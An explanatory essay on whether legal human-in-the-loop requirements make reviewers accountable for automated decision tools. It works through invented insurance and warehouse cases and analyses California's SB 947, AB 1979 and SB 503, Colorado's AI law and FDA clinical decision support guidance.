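# Do human-in-the-loop requirements make decision-makers accountable for AI tools they cannot meaningfully review?

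## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and what is it for?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that a person must take part in, or approve, a decision informed by an automated tool. Such rules cover dismissals, diagnoses, insurance denials and welfare benefits, where software gives a score, prediction or recommendation and a person formally decides. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that the policy scholar Ben Green found more than forty government policies that call for human oversight of algorithms.

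The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering. Early drawings of remotely operated machines show signals running from a sensor to a controller to a motor and back, with a human operator as part of the circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that an insurance or hiring decision has no such circuit. Information arrives from many places, a decision goes out, and the word "loop" does not describe what the person does.

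### An insurer, a tool and a physician

In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to a rehabilitation centre at her health insurer's expense. The insurer uses a tool licensed from a software company, which compares her record with those of past patients, predicts that she will be ready to go home after 17 days, and recommends that payment stop then. A physician on the insurer's staff must approve or overrule the recommendation, and has sixty such files to close that day, about eight minutes each. The patient caught a chest infection in her second week and lost several days of physiotherapy. The centre's nursing notes record the infection, but the billing codes the tool relies on do not. The physician approves the recommendation, payment stops, and the woman goes home and falls on the stairs.

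The software company is the developer. Its engineers chose the billing codes, and they know what data the model was trained on and which kinds of patient it tends to get wrong, but they have never seen this woman's file. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the tool to use. It picked the tool, set the physician's workload, and decides what happens to staff who disagree with the tool too often. The physician is the reviewer, who knows medicine but sees only a date and a short summary, and controls little beyond the approval. The patient knows how weak she still feels, but can only appeal the decision.

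Strandburg (2019) argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that arrangements like this depend on explanations passing between the people who set the goals, those who develop the criteria and those who apply them. In this case, the physician receives mostly a date.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The most widely used definition of accountability, from the public-administration scholar Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a medical board. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

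Responsibility is a moral notion. A person is responsible for an outcome when it would be fair to blame or credit them for it. This normally requires a duty to attend to the matter and enough understanding and control to have acted differently. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty, so it is one of the consequences a forum can impose.

In the hip case, liability, responsibility and accountability can each be present without one of the others. If a court orders the physician to pay damages, the physician is liable, but hardly responsible for missing an infection that appeared nowhere on the screen. The engineers who settled for billing codes, and the managers who allotted eight minutes a file, may bear much of the moral responsibility but owe the patient nothing in law. If the insurer pays a confidential settlement and explains nothing, it has met a liability, but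 nobody has had to justify the decision, which is most of what Bovens means by accountability.

If a medical board calls the physician in, the physician can honestly say only that the tool gave a date and that nothing in the summary contradicted it. To learn why the tool gave that date, the board would have to question the developer, but a rule that regulates only the physician's signature gives it no way to do so.

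### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

"In the loop" covers several different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts them by what would happen if the person did nothing. In the first arrangement, the process cannot produce a decision without the person. For example, a patient's cover might continue until the physician signs. In the second, the decision goes through unless the person stops or changes it, as when cover lapses at midnight on day 17 unless the physician objects. The screen might look identical in both cases, but a physician too busy to respond would prolong the patient's care in the first and end it in the second.

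Some people who influence the tool never see an individual file before the decision takes effect. The insurer's medical director might write a rule in advance that the tool may not recommend discharge within ten days of an infection, and revise the rule as results come in. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. An auditor might read a month's denials afterward, which is too late to help those patients but could help later ones.

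Many writers use "in the loop" only for a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" for a person who monitors the system and can step in. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in a particular decision as "in the loop", and legislators often use the term at least as broadly.

Baum and Laux conclude from their scheme that a person who must click "approve" on every file may oversee nothing, even though such a gate sounds like the safest arrangement. On their account, an overseer stands somewhat outside a process and is prepared and able to correct it, whereas someone whose click the process needs is part of it. They accept that one person can do both jobs, and that sometimes nobody else is available. In that case, they suggest that a second, independent person look at the pattern of decisions rather than at single files. In the insurer's office,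 that person might notice that patients with infections keep losing their cover early, which a physician working through a queue is unlikely to see.

### What the person is there to do

Legislators seldom say why they require a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, and one person may serve several at once.

| Role | Purpose | In the insurer case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | The physician spots the infection and extends the stay |
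| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the tool fails | The physician decides unaided during a software outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | The physician writes to the patient explaining the denial |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | A fellow human being considers her situation |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | The physician's name is on the denial |
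| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | The insurer can tell a regulator that doctors review every denial |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Denials go out no faster than physicians can sign |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | The insurer goes on employing physicians |
| Interface | Help people deal with the software | The physician translates the tool's output for the family |

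Some of these roles require a capable reviewer, while others only require someone to be there. The physician has to open the file to correct errors, but can stand in, keep a job and take the blame without reading it. A law that demands "human review" without stating a purpose is therefore hard to evaluate, because the same physician could be failing at one role and performing another well.

Human correction can be valuable. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers add, and a 44 percent error rate is still a serious problem. After a class action,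 the state nonetheless agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

### The MABA-MABA trap

That remedy rests on the old idea that people and machines have complementary strengths. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed the tasks that humans do better and those that machines do better. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent, while people are flexible and understand context, so it seems to follow that a machine plus a person will have all four qualities.

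Crootof and colleagues call this inference a trap. Putting a person and a machine together creates a new system with faults of its own. The person's skills fade from lack of use, and information gets lost at handover. People also tend to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

Their most telling example comes from the US Navy. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode as a precaution. The captain did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen pass the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide,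 then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

The insurer's plan has a similar flaw. It relies on the physician to handle the unusual patients while the tool handles the routine ones, but nothing on the screen marks this patient as unusual. The physician opens her file with the answer already filled in, after dozens of files in which the answer was probably fine, so nothing prompts the flexible thinking her case needs.

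Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state the human reviewer's purpose, and then to regulate the whole human-machine system instead of the person alone. None of this is an argument against human reviewers, and they take no general position on whether a human or a machine should decide.

### In the loop, or only apparently

A reviewer can also be there for show. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) classifies decision systems by whether a human really influences particular cases and whether one appears to from outside. It uses "manifest humanity" for systems where both are true and "full automation" for those where neither is. The other two combinations mislead people. In one, a human appears to influence cases but doesn't. In the other, "faux automation", a seemingly automatic service relies on hidden workers. For example, the expense-report app Expensify had contractors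 type up receipts that its users thought a machine was reading.

The remaining combination, a visible human without influence, matters most for legal review. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for a leftover feature kept as ornament, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The clerk may be sympathetic but has no power to make an exception, so the driver gains nothing by arguing. The public also loses, because people who believe that humans are making the decisions will not ask whether they want those decisions automated.

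The physician in the insurer case could be such a figure. Suppose the insurer's staff, by unwritten practice, confirm the tool's date unless a manager agrees to a different one. The denial letter carries a doctor's signature, so the patient's daughter calls to plead with the doctor, but the call is pointless. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this "quasi-automation" and notes that special legal safeguards often apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives companies an incentive to escape them by adding a person who rubber-stamps the tool's decisions.

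Scholars disagree on whether someone who merely rubber-stamps an AI tool's output counts as being in the loop. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude such a person because they require meaningful influence. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include them, because the law regularly puts people in this position without making sure that they can do the job. The second usage is better for judging legal rules because it separates the question of whether a deployer has complied from the question of whether anyone has reviewed anything.

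### Four conditions of meaningful review

To review the file in earnest, the physician would need information, competence, time and authority. Crootof and colleagues write that a person with the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision might legitimately be held responsible for it. Wagner's seven tests for quasi-automation include the same four elements, along with the support the reviewer receives, how far the reviewer must adapt to the system, and how much liability the reviewer carries.

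*Information.* The reviewer needs the facts of the case and some understanding of how the tool reached its result and where it is weak. The physician does not have the nursing notes and has not been warned that the tool uses only billing codes. More detail about the model's reasoning would not reveal the infection, because the infection was never in the model's inputs. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance calls for reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

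*Competence.* If the physician were an eye specialist who had never managed recovery from a hip fracture, the full notes would help only a little. Machines also make different mistakes from people, so knowing the tool is a separate skill that even a good specialist may lack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the tool is known to have been wrong.

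*Time.* Eight minutes may be enough to read a summary, but not to obtain notes from another organisation and telephone the ward. Some decision-makers have much less time. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

The reviewer needs the *authority* to overrule the tool. The physician has a button marked "overrule", but pressing it is risky if the insurer counts overrides and raises them at the annual appraisal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that overruling must not harm the reviewer's career where the employer measures throughput. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add willingness to the list, since a reviewer may have full permission to intervene and still not feel that it is their place.

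Wagner would go further and expect reviewers to use their authority regularly, treating very rare disagreement as a sign that they have too little of it. That inference seems too quick, because physicians will also agree with a tool nearly all the time if it is nearly always right. A low override rate therefore means little until somebody checks the approved files for errors.

Failing any one of the four conditions is enough to defeat the review. A specialist with the full notes and plenty of time still cannot help the patient if the insurer will not let the decision change. The physician provides almost none of these conditions. The insurer sets the workload, hires and trains the staff, and decides what consequences they face for overriding the tool, while the developer has much of the information about the tool's weaknesses. Whether a human-in-the-loop requirement secures meaningful review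 therefore depends heavily on whether it binds the insurer and the developer or only requires a signature.

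## What do laws aimed at managers require, and of whom?

California's main rule on automated firing binds only employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated tool to fire or discipline an employee. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), applies to private firms and public bodies of any size. It exempts some defence and aviation work, and unionised workplaces whose contracts expressly waive the law and protect staff from algorithmic management by other means.

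The law covers any process that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the process assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. This would include a program that ranks warehouse staff by speed, but not a plain database. The review requirement does not cover hiring, so it would not apply to applicant-screening software like that at issue in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

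*SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis of an early June draft of the bill, cites the case of a California software developer whose employer's system fired him because of a data error. The system locked him out of his office and workstation with no human involved, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company resolved the problem.

### Solely, primarily, or neither

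Suppose a warehouse buys a tool that scores packers by how many parcels their hand-held scanners count. One packer's scanner has a failing battery and misses a third of her parcels. The tool ranks her last and recommends dismissing her.

If a warehouse fires a worker based only on a tool's score, it breaks the law. If it relies "primarily" on the score, it must have a human corroborate the decision before firing her, and it must tell her about the tool. If the score is a lesser factor, the warehouse doesn't have to do either. Some uses are always banned. For example, no employer may use a tool to infer an employee's religion or disability, or to predict that employees will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

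Whether an employer must investigate therefore depends largely on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. The packer's manager could say that he already had doubts about her and that the score confirmed them. An April 2026 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 947* avoided this difficulty by requiring a human investigation whenever an employer used a tool's output "to assist" in the decision. Legislators had narrowed that to primary reliance by June.

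The burden of proof makes up for some of this vagueness. Once a regulator or prosecutor shows that an employer used a tool to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules, which is sensible because the employer has the records. But someone must first find out that the employer used a tool, and the packer gets a notice only if the warehouse itself concludes that it relied primarily on the score.

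The clause also seems to contain a drafting slip. It shifts the burden when the employer used a tool for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. Deactivation means cutting a gig worker off from an app, and legislators removed the word almost everywhere else when they dropped independent contractors from the bill. A court might well read the clause as covering ordinary firings, but an employer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

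### What counts as corroboration

The reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data that went into the tool's output, or with other relevant information such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employment law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), told employers that a manager "will need to review" this other material. That overstates the duty, because the law lists these items as things that supporting information "may include", and the tool's own data is enough without them.

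In the warehouse, the manager can open the scanner log, see that the packer's counts are low, and confirm the score. But the scanner's failing battery made both the log and the score wrong, so the manager would have to count the parcels on her pallets to find the error. Checking the log would still catch some mistakes, such as a score that belongs to a colleague with a similar name. Like a review of the hip patient's billing codes, though, it misses the fact that matters because that fact never entered the data.

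As late as June, a stricter version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). Legislators cut those words before the final vote.

The employer may not use the output to fire or discipline anyone if it cannot corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This is the law's most useful provision, because it makes the reviewer's finding legally binding on the employer. If a manager discovers the battery fault, the warehouse may not use the score to dismiss the packer, though it could still do so on other evidence.

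The law does little to make that discovery likely. It sets no minimum time for the review and does not require the reviewer to have any training or to be independent of whoever wants the dismissal. Its ban on retaliation protects employees who assert their rights or help to enforce the law, but does not expressly mention reviewers who disagree with a tool's output.

### Notice and enforcement

An employer that relied primarily on a tool must give the employee a separate, plain-language notice along with the decision. The notice must disclose this reliance, state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a contact, and explain that the employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the tool used. The packer would learn that somebody had checked the decision, but not what they had looked at. A description of "scanner counts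 for March" might prompt her to mention the battery, but only after she had lost her job.

She cannot sue under this law. The early June draft would have let her, but under the final version only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring a case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although prosecutors can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. The Commissioner's capacity may limit enforcement more than the size of the penalty does. California has nearly 17 million wage and salary workers. When legislators considered a similar bill in 2025, the Commissioner's office said it would need more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses in *SB 7* (2025).

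### The bill Newsom vetoed

The same state senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced that earlier bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. It would have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before introducing a tool that affected pay, schedules, tasks or almost anything else about their jobs. It would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as a tool's main input.

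Newsom wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about automated firing, but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He thought the limit on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked before adding legislation. He did not object to human review of dismissals as such, which helps explain why SB 947 kept that requirement but dropped the advance notices.

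| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 in late June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a tool is used | Yes | No | No |
| Who is covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task under primary reliance | Review the output and any other relevant information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate, from the tool's own data or other information |
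| Output that fails the review | No specific rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Developer's name | In the advance notice | On request | No duty to disclose |
| Completed impact assessments | No duty to disclose | On request | No duty to disclose |

Business groups opposed both bills. A coalition of employers argued in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2025) that SB 7's definitions would cover simple scheduling software and produce so many notices that workers would stop finding them useful. The coalition also thought it inappropriate to treat contractors like employees, and predicted that each request for data could take dozens of hours of staff or legal time. It wanted notices only for consequential decisions, such as firing and discipline, "where there is little to no human involvement".

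A similar coalition told legislators in 2026 that SB 947 would bring compliance costs and litigation for even the smallest employers and discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. It also objected that the bill was not tailored to employees whom a tool alone had fired or disciplined. The objection about breadth had some merit against SB 7, but it is weaker against the enacted SB 947, whose review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal.

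### What the manager can get from the developer

To test the packer's score properly, the manager would want to know how the tool treats missing scans, how often its low scores are wrong, and whether other customers have reported faulty scanners. The developer is most likely to know, but SB 947 doesn't require developers to answer such questions or impose any other duties on them. The June draft would have let a dismissed worker obtain the developer's name, but the final text dropped that provision. SB 7 originally applied some of its prohibitions to developers too, but the Assembly limited the whole bill to employers.

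The remaining option is the contract, and CDF Labor Law advises employers to consider whether their agreements with developers cover transparency, access to data and help with compliance. A supermarket chain might be able to insist on such terms, but a firm with thirty employees probably has to accept whatever the developer offers.

The employers' own letter on SB 7 supports this worry. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued against making employers tell workers which "key parameters" affect a tool's output, because an employer might not know them unless the developer disclosed them, and the developer might consider the information proprietary. This is an equally good reason to doubt that a manager can check the tool. Legislators could have dealt with the problem by requiring developers to inform their customers, but they dropped the disclosures to workers instead.

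SB 947 may still put some indirect pressure on developers, because employers have less use for a score they cannot corroborate. But the pressure is slight as long as employers can corroborate a score with a printout of the tool's own input data.

### When a reviewer takes the tool outside the rules

SB 947 makes human review a condition of using a tool. Under the privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology that the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted in 2025, human involvement is instead grounds for complete exemption. Those regulations bind businesses covered by the state's main consumer privacy law, and SB 947 leaves the regulations in force. Employers therefore must consider both sets of rules, as Wilson Turner Kosmo's *June 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) pointed out while SB 947 was still pending.

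The regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A tool does so when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

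If the warehouse manager meets all three, the regulations do not cover the scoring tool for that decision, so the duties they impose do not apply, including notice before use and an explanation on request of how the tool reached its result.

This standard is more demanding than the one in SB 947. A reviewer who only reread the scanner log would probably not meet it, because the packer's output is relevant and easy to check. The standard covers the reviewer's competence and authority and some of the information they need, but it sets no minimum time for review. It also gives employers a reason to appoint capable reviewers with real power, because doing so spares them paperwork.

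The employer makes the first judgement about whether its reviewer qualifies. This gives it the incentive Wagner described, to add a person to the process to escape the rules for automated decisions. A packer who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved, or to ask whether her manager knew how to interpret it. An employer that claims her manager weighed the score against other evidence can also claim that it did not rely "primarily" on the tool, which removes the notice requirement under SB 947. The packer has lost little if her manager did weigh the evidence, but if he didn't, both laws depend on someone outside the company finding out.

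### Colorado's duties on developers

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required developers as well as deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups. Developers would also have had to give deployers documentation on the tool's training data, known limitations and testing, so managers would have had more information than the tool's score.

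The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and it then faced a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. The state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

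The new law drops the duty of care for both developers and deployers. Deployers also no longer have to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments or report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) says the remaining requirements centre on "transparency, notice, recordkeeping, and human review". The law applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

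Even in this reduced form, Colorado's law differs from California's in two ways that matter to a reviewer. It covers tools that may "materially influence" a consequential decision, which seems a lower threshold than primary reliance, so a deployer would find it harder to avoid the law by pointing to a human who weighed other evidence. It also still places duties on developers. In its summary of the law, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists technical documentation that developers must give deployers, and expects the attorney general's rules to settle the specifics. Those rules could determine whether a reviewer learns which cases a tool tends to get wrong or receives only a general description of the product.

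## What do laws aimed at physicians and health insurers require, and of whom?

In American health care, federal oversight of a tool's developer can depend on whether a physician can check the tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and often examines a device before the developer may sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support, meaning tools that support decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools qualify, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the current version, dated 29 January.

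### An exemption that depends on the physician

Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
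4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

One of the FDA's examples shows how independent review affects regulation. A program reads a patient's record and lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them, and reports any data it could not find. The FDA does not regulate it as a device.

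The other program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But physicians cannot tell which details the program uses from the record, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or what a recommendation is based on. The FDA treats this program as a device solely because it fails the independent-review criterion.

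Software for urgent decisions is also not exempt, because a physician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review its output. This is one reason software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counts as a device.

The FDA loosened its reading of the act in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had required software to offer more than one recommendation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. It applies the same policy to some risk scores, such as software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but not to software that predicts such an event within the next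 24 hours.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, complained that it added conditions the statute did not contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, wrote that the revised guidance relaxed key device requirements and that research had to keep pace with the tools' deployment. When a tool gives a single recommendation, the physician also has no alternative on the screen to compare it with, and the developer is the first to judge whether other options would be appropriate.

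### Does anyone carry out the review?

The independent-review criterion concerns what the developer intends to make possible, whether or not physicians then review anything. California's privacy regulations for employers are stricter on this point, since they exempt a tool's output only if a reviewer analyses it along with other relevant information.

The FDA's recommendations deal thoroughly with information, one of the four conditions of meaningful review. Developers should describe in plain language the tool's inputs, its method, the data behind it and its validation results, and should flag missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. The recommendations mostly assume that the professional has the time and competence to review the tool's advice. In the kidney example, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. The recommendations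 do not cover the professional's authority to reject the tool's advice in a particular hospital.

A developer can make those assumptions in good faith and still be wrong, because the hospital sets the physician's schedule. Suppose a kidney specialist has ten minutes per patient. The software links to the guidelines and explains how it matched them to the patient, but she read the explanation once, a year ago, and now accepts the top option without opening it. The software stays exempt because she could have reviewed the recommendation. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but a test could show that physicians understand the explanation without showing that they will read it in a busy clinic.

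The FDA says that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 paper, published by an aerospace institute before smartphones were common. More recent evidence would help, but the paper's age does not show that physicians have stopped over-relying on software. If they also over-rely on it when they have plenty of time, the exemption itself becomes harder to defend.

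There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. Physicians consult textbooks and guidelines without the FDA's involvement, and a program that finds the right page and shows why it applies adds little risk. The criterion also gives developers a reason to be open, since the mammogram program might escape device regulation if its developer disclosed what the FDA found missing. This reasoning suits software that applies a published rule, because a physician can apply the rule too and compare the answers. It suits a statistical model less well, because a physician can read a fair description of the model's training data and still have no practical way to check whether its answer for one patient is right.

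Device regulation does not guarantee a reliable tool either. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2 percent of the devices it had cleared. The essay adds that the FDA never designed its oversight to track changes in a product's performance after it goes on sale.

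Many tools may also escape both kinds of checking. *Bridging the gap*, a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Corso, Kim and colleagues, led by researchers at MIT, argues that ambiguous rules and light enforcement have let existing practice continue. Health systems know that some of the software they use falls under the FDA's authority, but have little reason to change. An MIT article about the viewpoint, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, says that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have built such tools into their workflows, and that the FDA has never reviewed many of them. It mentions sepsis scores and alerts for deteriorating patients, which are close to the FDA's examples of regulated devices.

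The word "many" gives no exact number, and some unreviewed tools will legitimately qualify for the exemption. Without a public list, outsiders cannot easily tell which ones do. Corso and colleagues therefore propose public disclosure of decision-support software, structured talks between industry and the FDA, and updated guidance. The January revision supplied new guidance but did not create a public list.

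Physicians' organisations and other provider groups have their own reason to want more regulation of developers. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that in October 2026 these groups urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

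### AB 1979 and the ability to disagree

California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices. From 1 January 2027, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision-support tool informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed staff, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

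AB 1979 applies whenever care is "informed by" a tool, so a hospital cannot avoid it by saying that the tool played only a minor part. SB 947's test of primary reliance gives employers more room to make that argument. But AB 1979's requirements for hospitals are modest. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), an April draft would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a tool's output, and that a professional actually exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. By July, according to a later analysis by the board, the bill required only reasonable steps to preserve professionals' ability to exercise that judgement.

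Under the April draft, the kidney specialist's hospital would have had to ensure that she thought about the recommendation before approving it. Under the enacted version, the hospital can point out that she was free to choose another treatment. She could reply that ten minutes a patient left her no real ability to judge for herself. A regulator might accept that argument, but the law sets no limit on workload and does not define "reasonable steps".

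The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Its opponents included associations of physicians, hospitals and health plans, and the technology trade group TechNet, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As the physicians' opposition suggests, a law protecting professional judgement can also expose professionals to discipline.

Enforcement leans towards individual professionals. The facility has the duty to preserve judgement, but the law expressly gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians. Licensing boards can also seek injunctions where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. AB 1979 preserves regulators' other existing remedies but creates no penalty for a hospital that makes independent judgement impractical.

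The law also does not protect a specialist whose manager complains that she rejects the tool's advice too often. Newsom vetoed a separate bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians who override such tools. In *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Azra Bihorac observes that leaving judgement to the clinician does not settle what happens when she has to resist a system her own institution bought and encourages everyone to use.

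AB 1979 places no duties on the developers of these tools. Its one provision aimed at technology companies applies the state's medical confidentiality law to businesses that offer health chatbots to consumers. This would not help the specialist check a recommendation.

### What SB 503 requires developers to disclose

A companion law, SB 503, takes effect on the same date and does bind developers. GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) gives the final text. Developers and health-care deployers must both make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". These are adverse effects on a person because of a protected characteristic, including worse access to care, worse care or worse outcomes. Developers must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk, and deployers must monitor the tools regularly and take proportionate steps to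 reduce it.

For each tool identified as risky, the developer must give deployers a statement of its intended uses and foreseeable risks, along with documentation on:

- the types of data used in training, including how well they represent different groups when demographic data exist;
- how the developer evaluated the tool's performance, limitations and bias;
- how the developer judged whether its data sources were suitable;
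- the tool's expected outputs and benefits;
- known or foreseeable risks of bias, and what the developer has done about them;
- how to use and monitor the tool.

The developer must also supply anything else deployers reasonably need to understand the outputs and watch for bias. It must provide all this at the first sale or on request, whichever comes first, and again after major updates. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law firm Reed Smith expects deployers to welcome the duty because developers have generally been unwilling to provide such material. The warehouse manager could not demand this kind of information under SB 947.

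SB 503 still does not cover many wrong recommendations. For example, an update could make the kidney program misread one laboratory's units and recommend the wrong treatment for patients of every background. The law would not require the developer to fix this fault, because the harm would not be based on a protected characteristic. The same is true of a tool that follows an outdated guideline, handles rare diseases badly or reports a nonexistent drug interaction, unless the errors affect a protected group more than others.

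SB 503 does not cover some errors even though they affect groups unequally. It takes its list of protected characteristics from California's main civil rights statute for businesses, which names race, sex, disability and primary language, among others, but not age. The law therefore might not cover a tool that works well for patients of 40 and badly for patients of 80, unless the tool's errors also track a characteristic on the list, such as disability.

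The duty to provide documentation has a related gap, because it covers only tools identified as carrying a foreseeable risk of bias, and the developer makes much of that assessment itself. A developer that finds no risk after a cursory check may conclude that it owes its customers no documentation. A hospital that suspects otherwise can make its own assessment, but without the documents that would help it most. Once the duty applies, the documents must cover the tool's general performance and limitations as well as bias, so they could help a hospital catch other kinds of error.

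The information goes to the deployer, and SB 503 does not require the hospital to pass it on to the specialist who reviews the recommendations. The law also names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. Public prosecutors might be able to pursue a violation under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but nobody has tested this yet.

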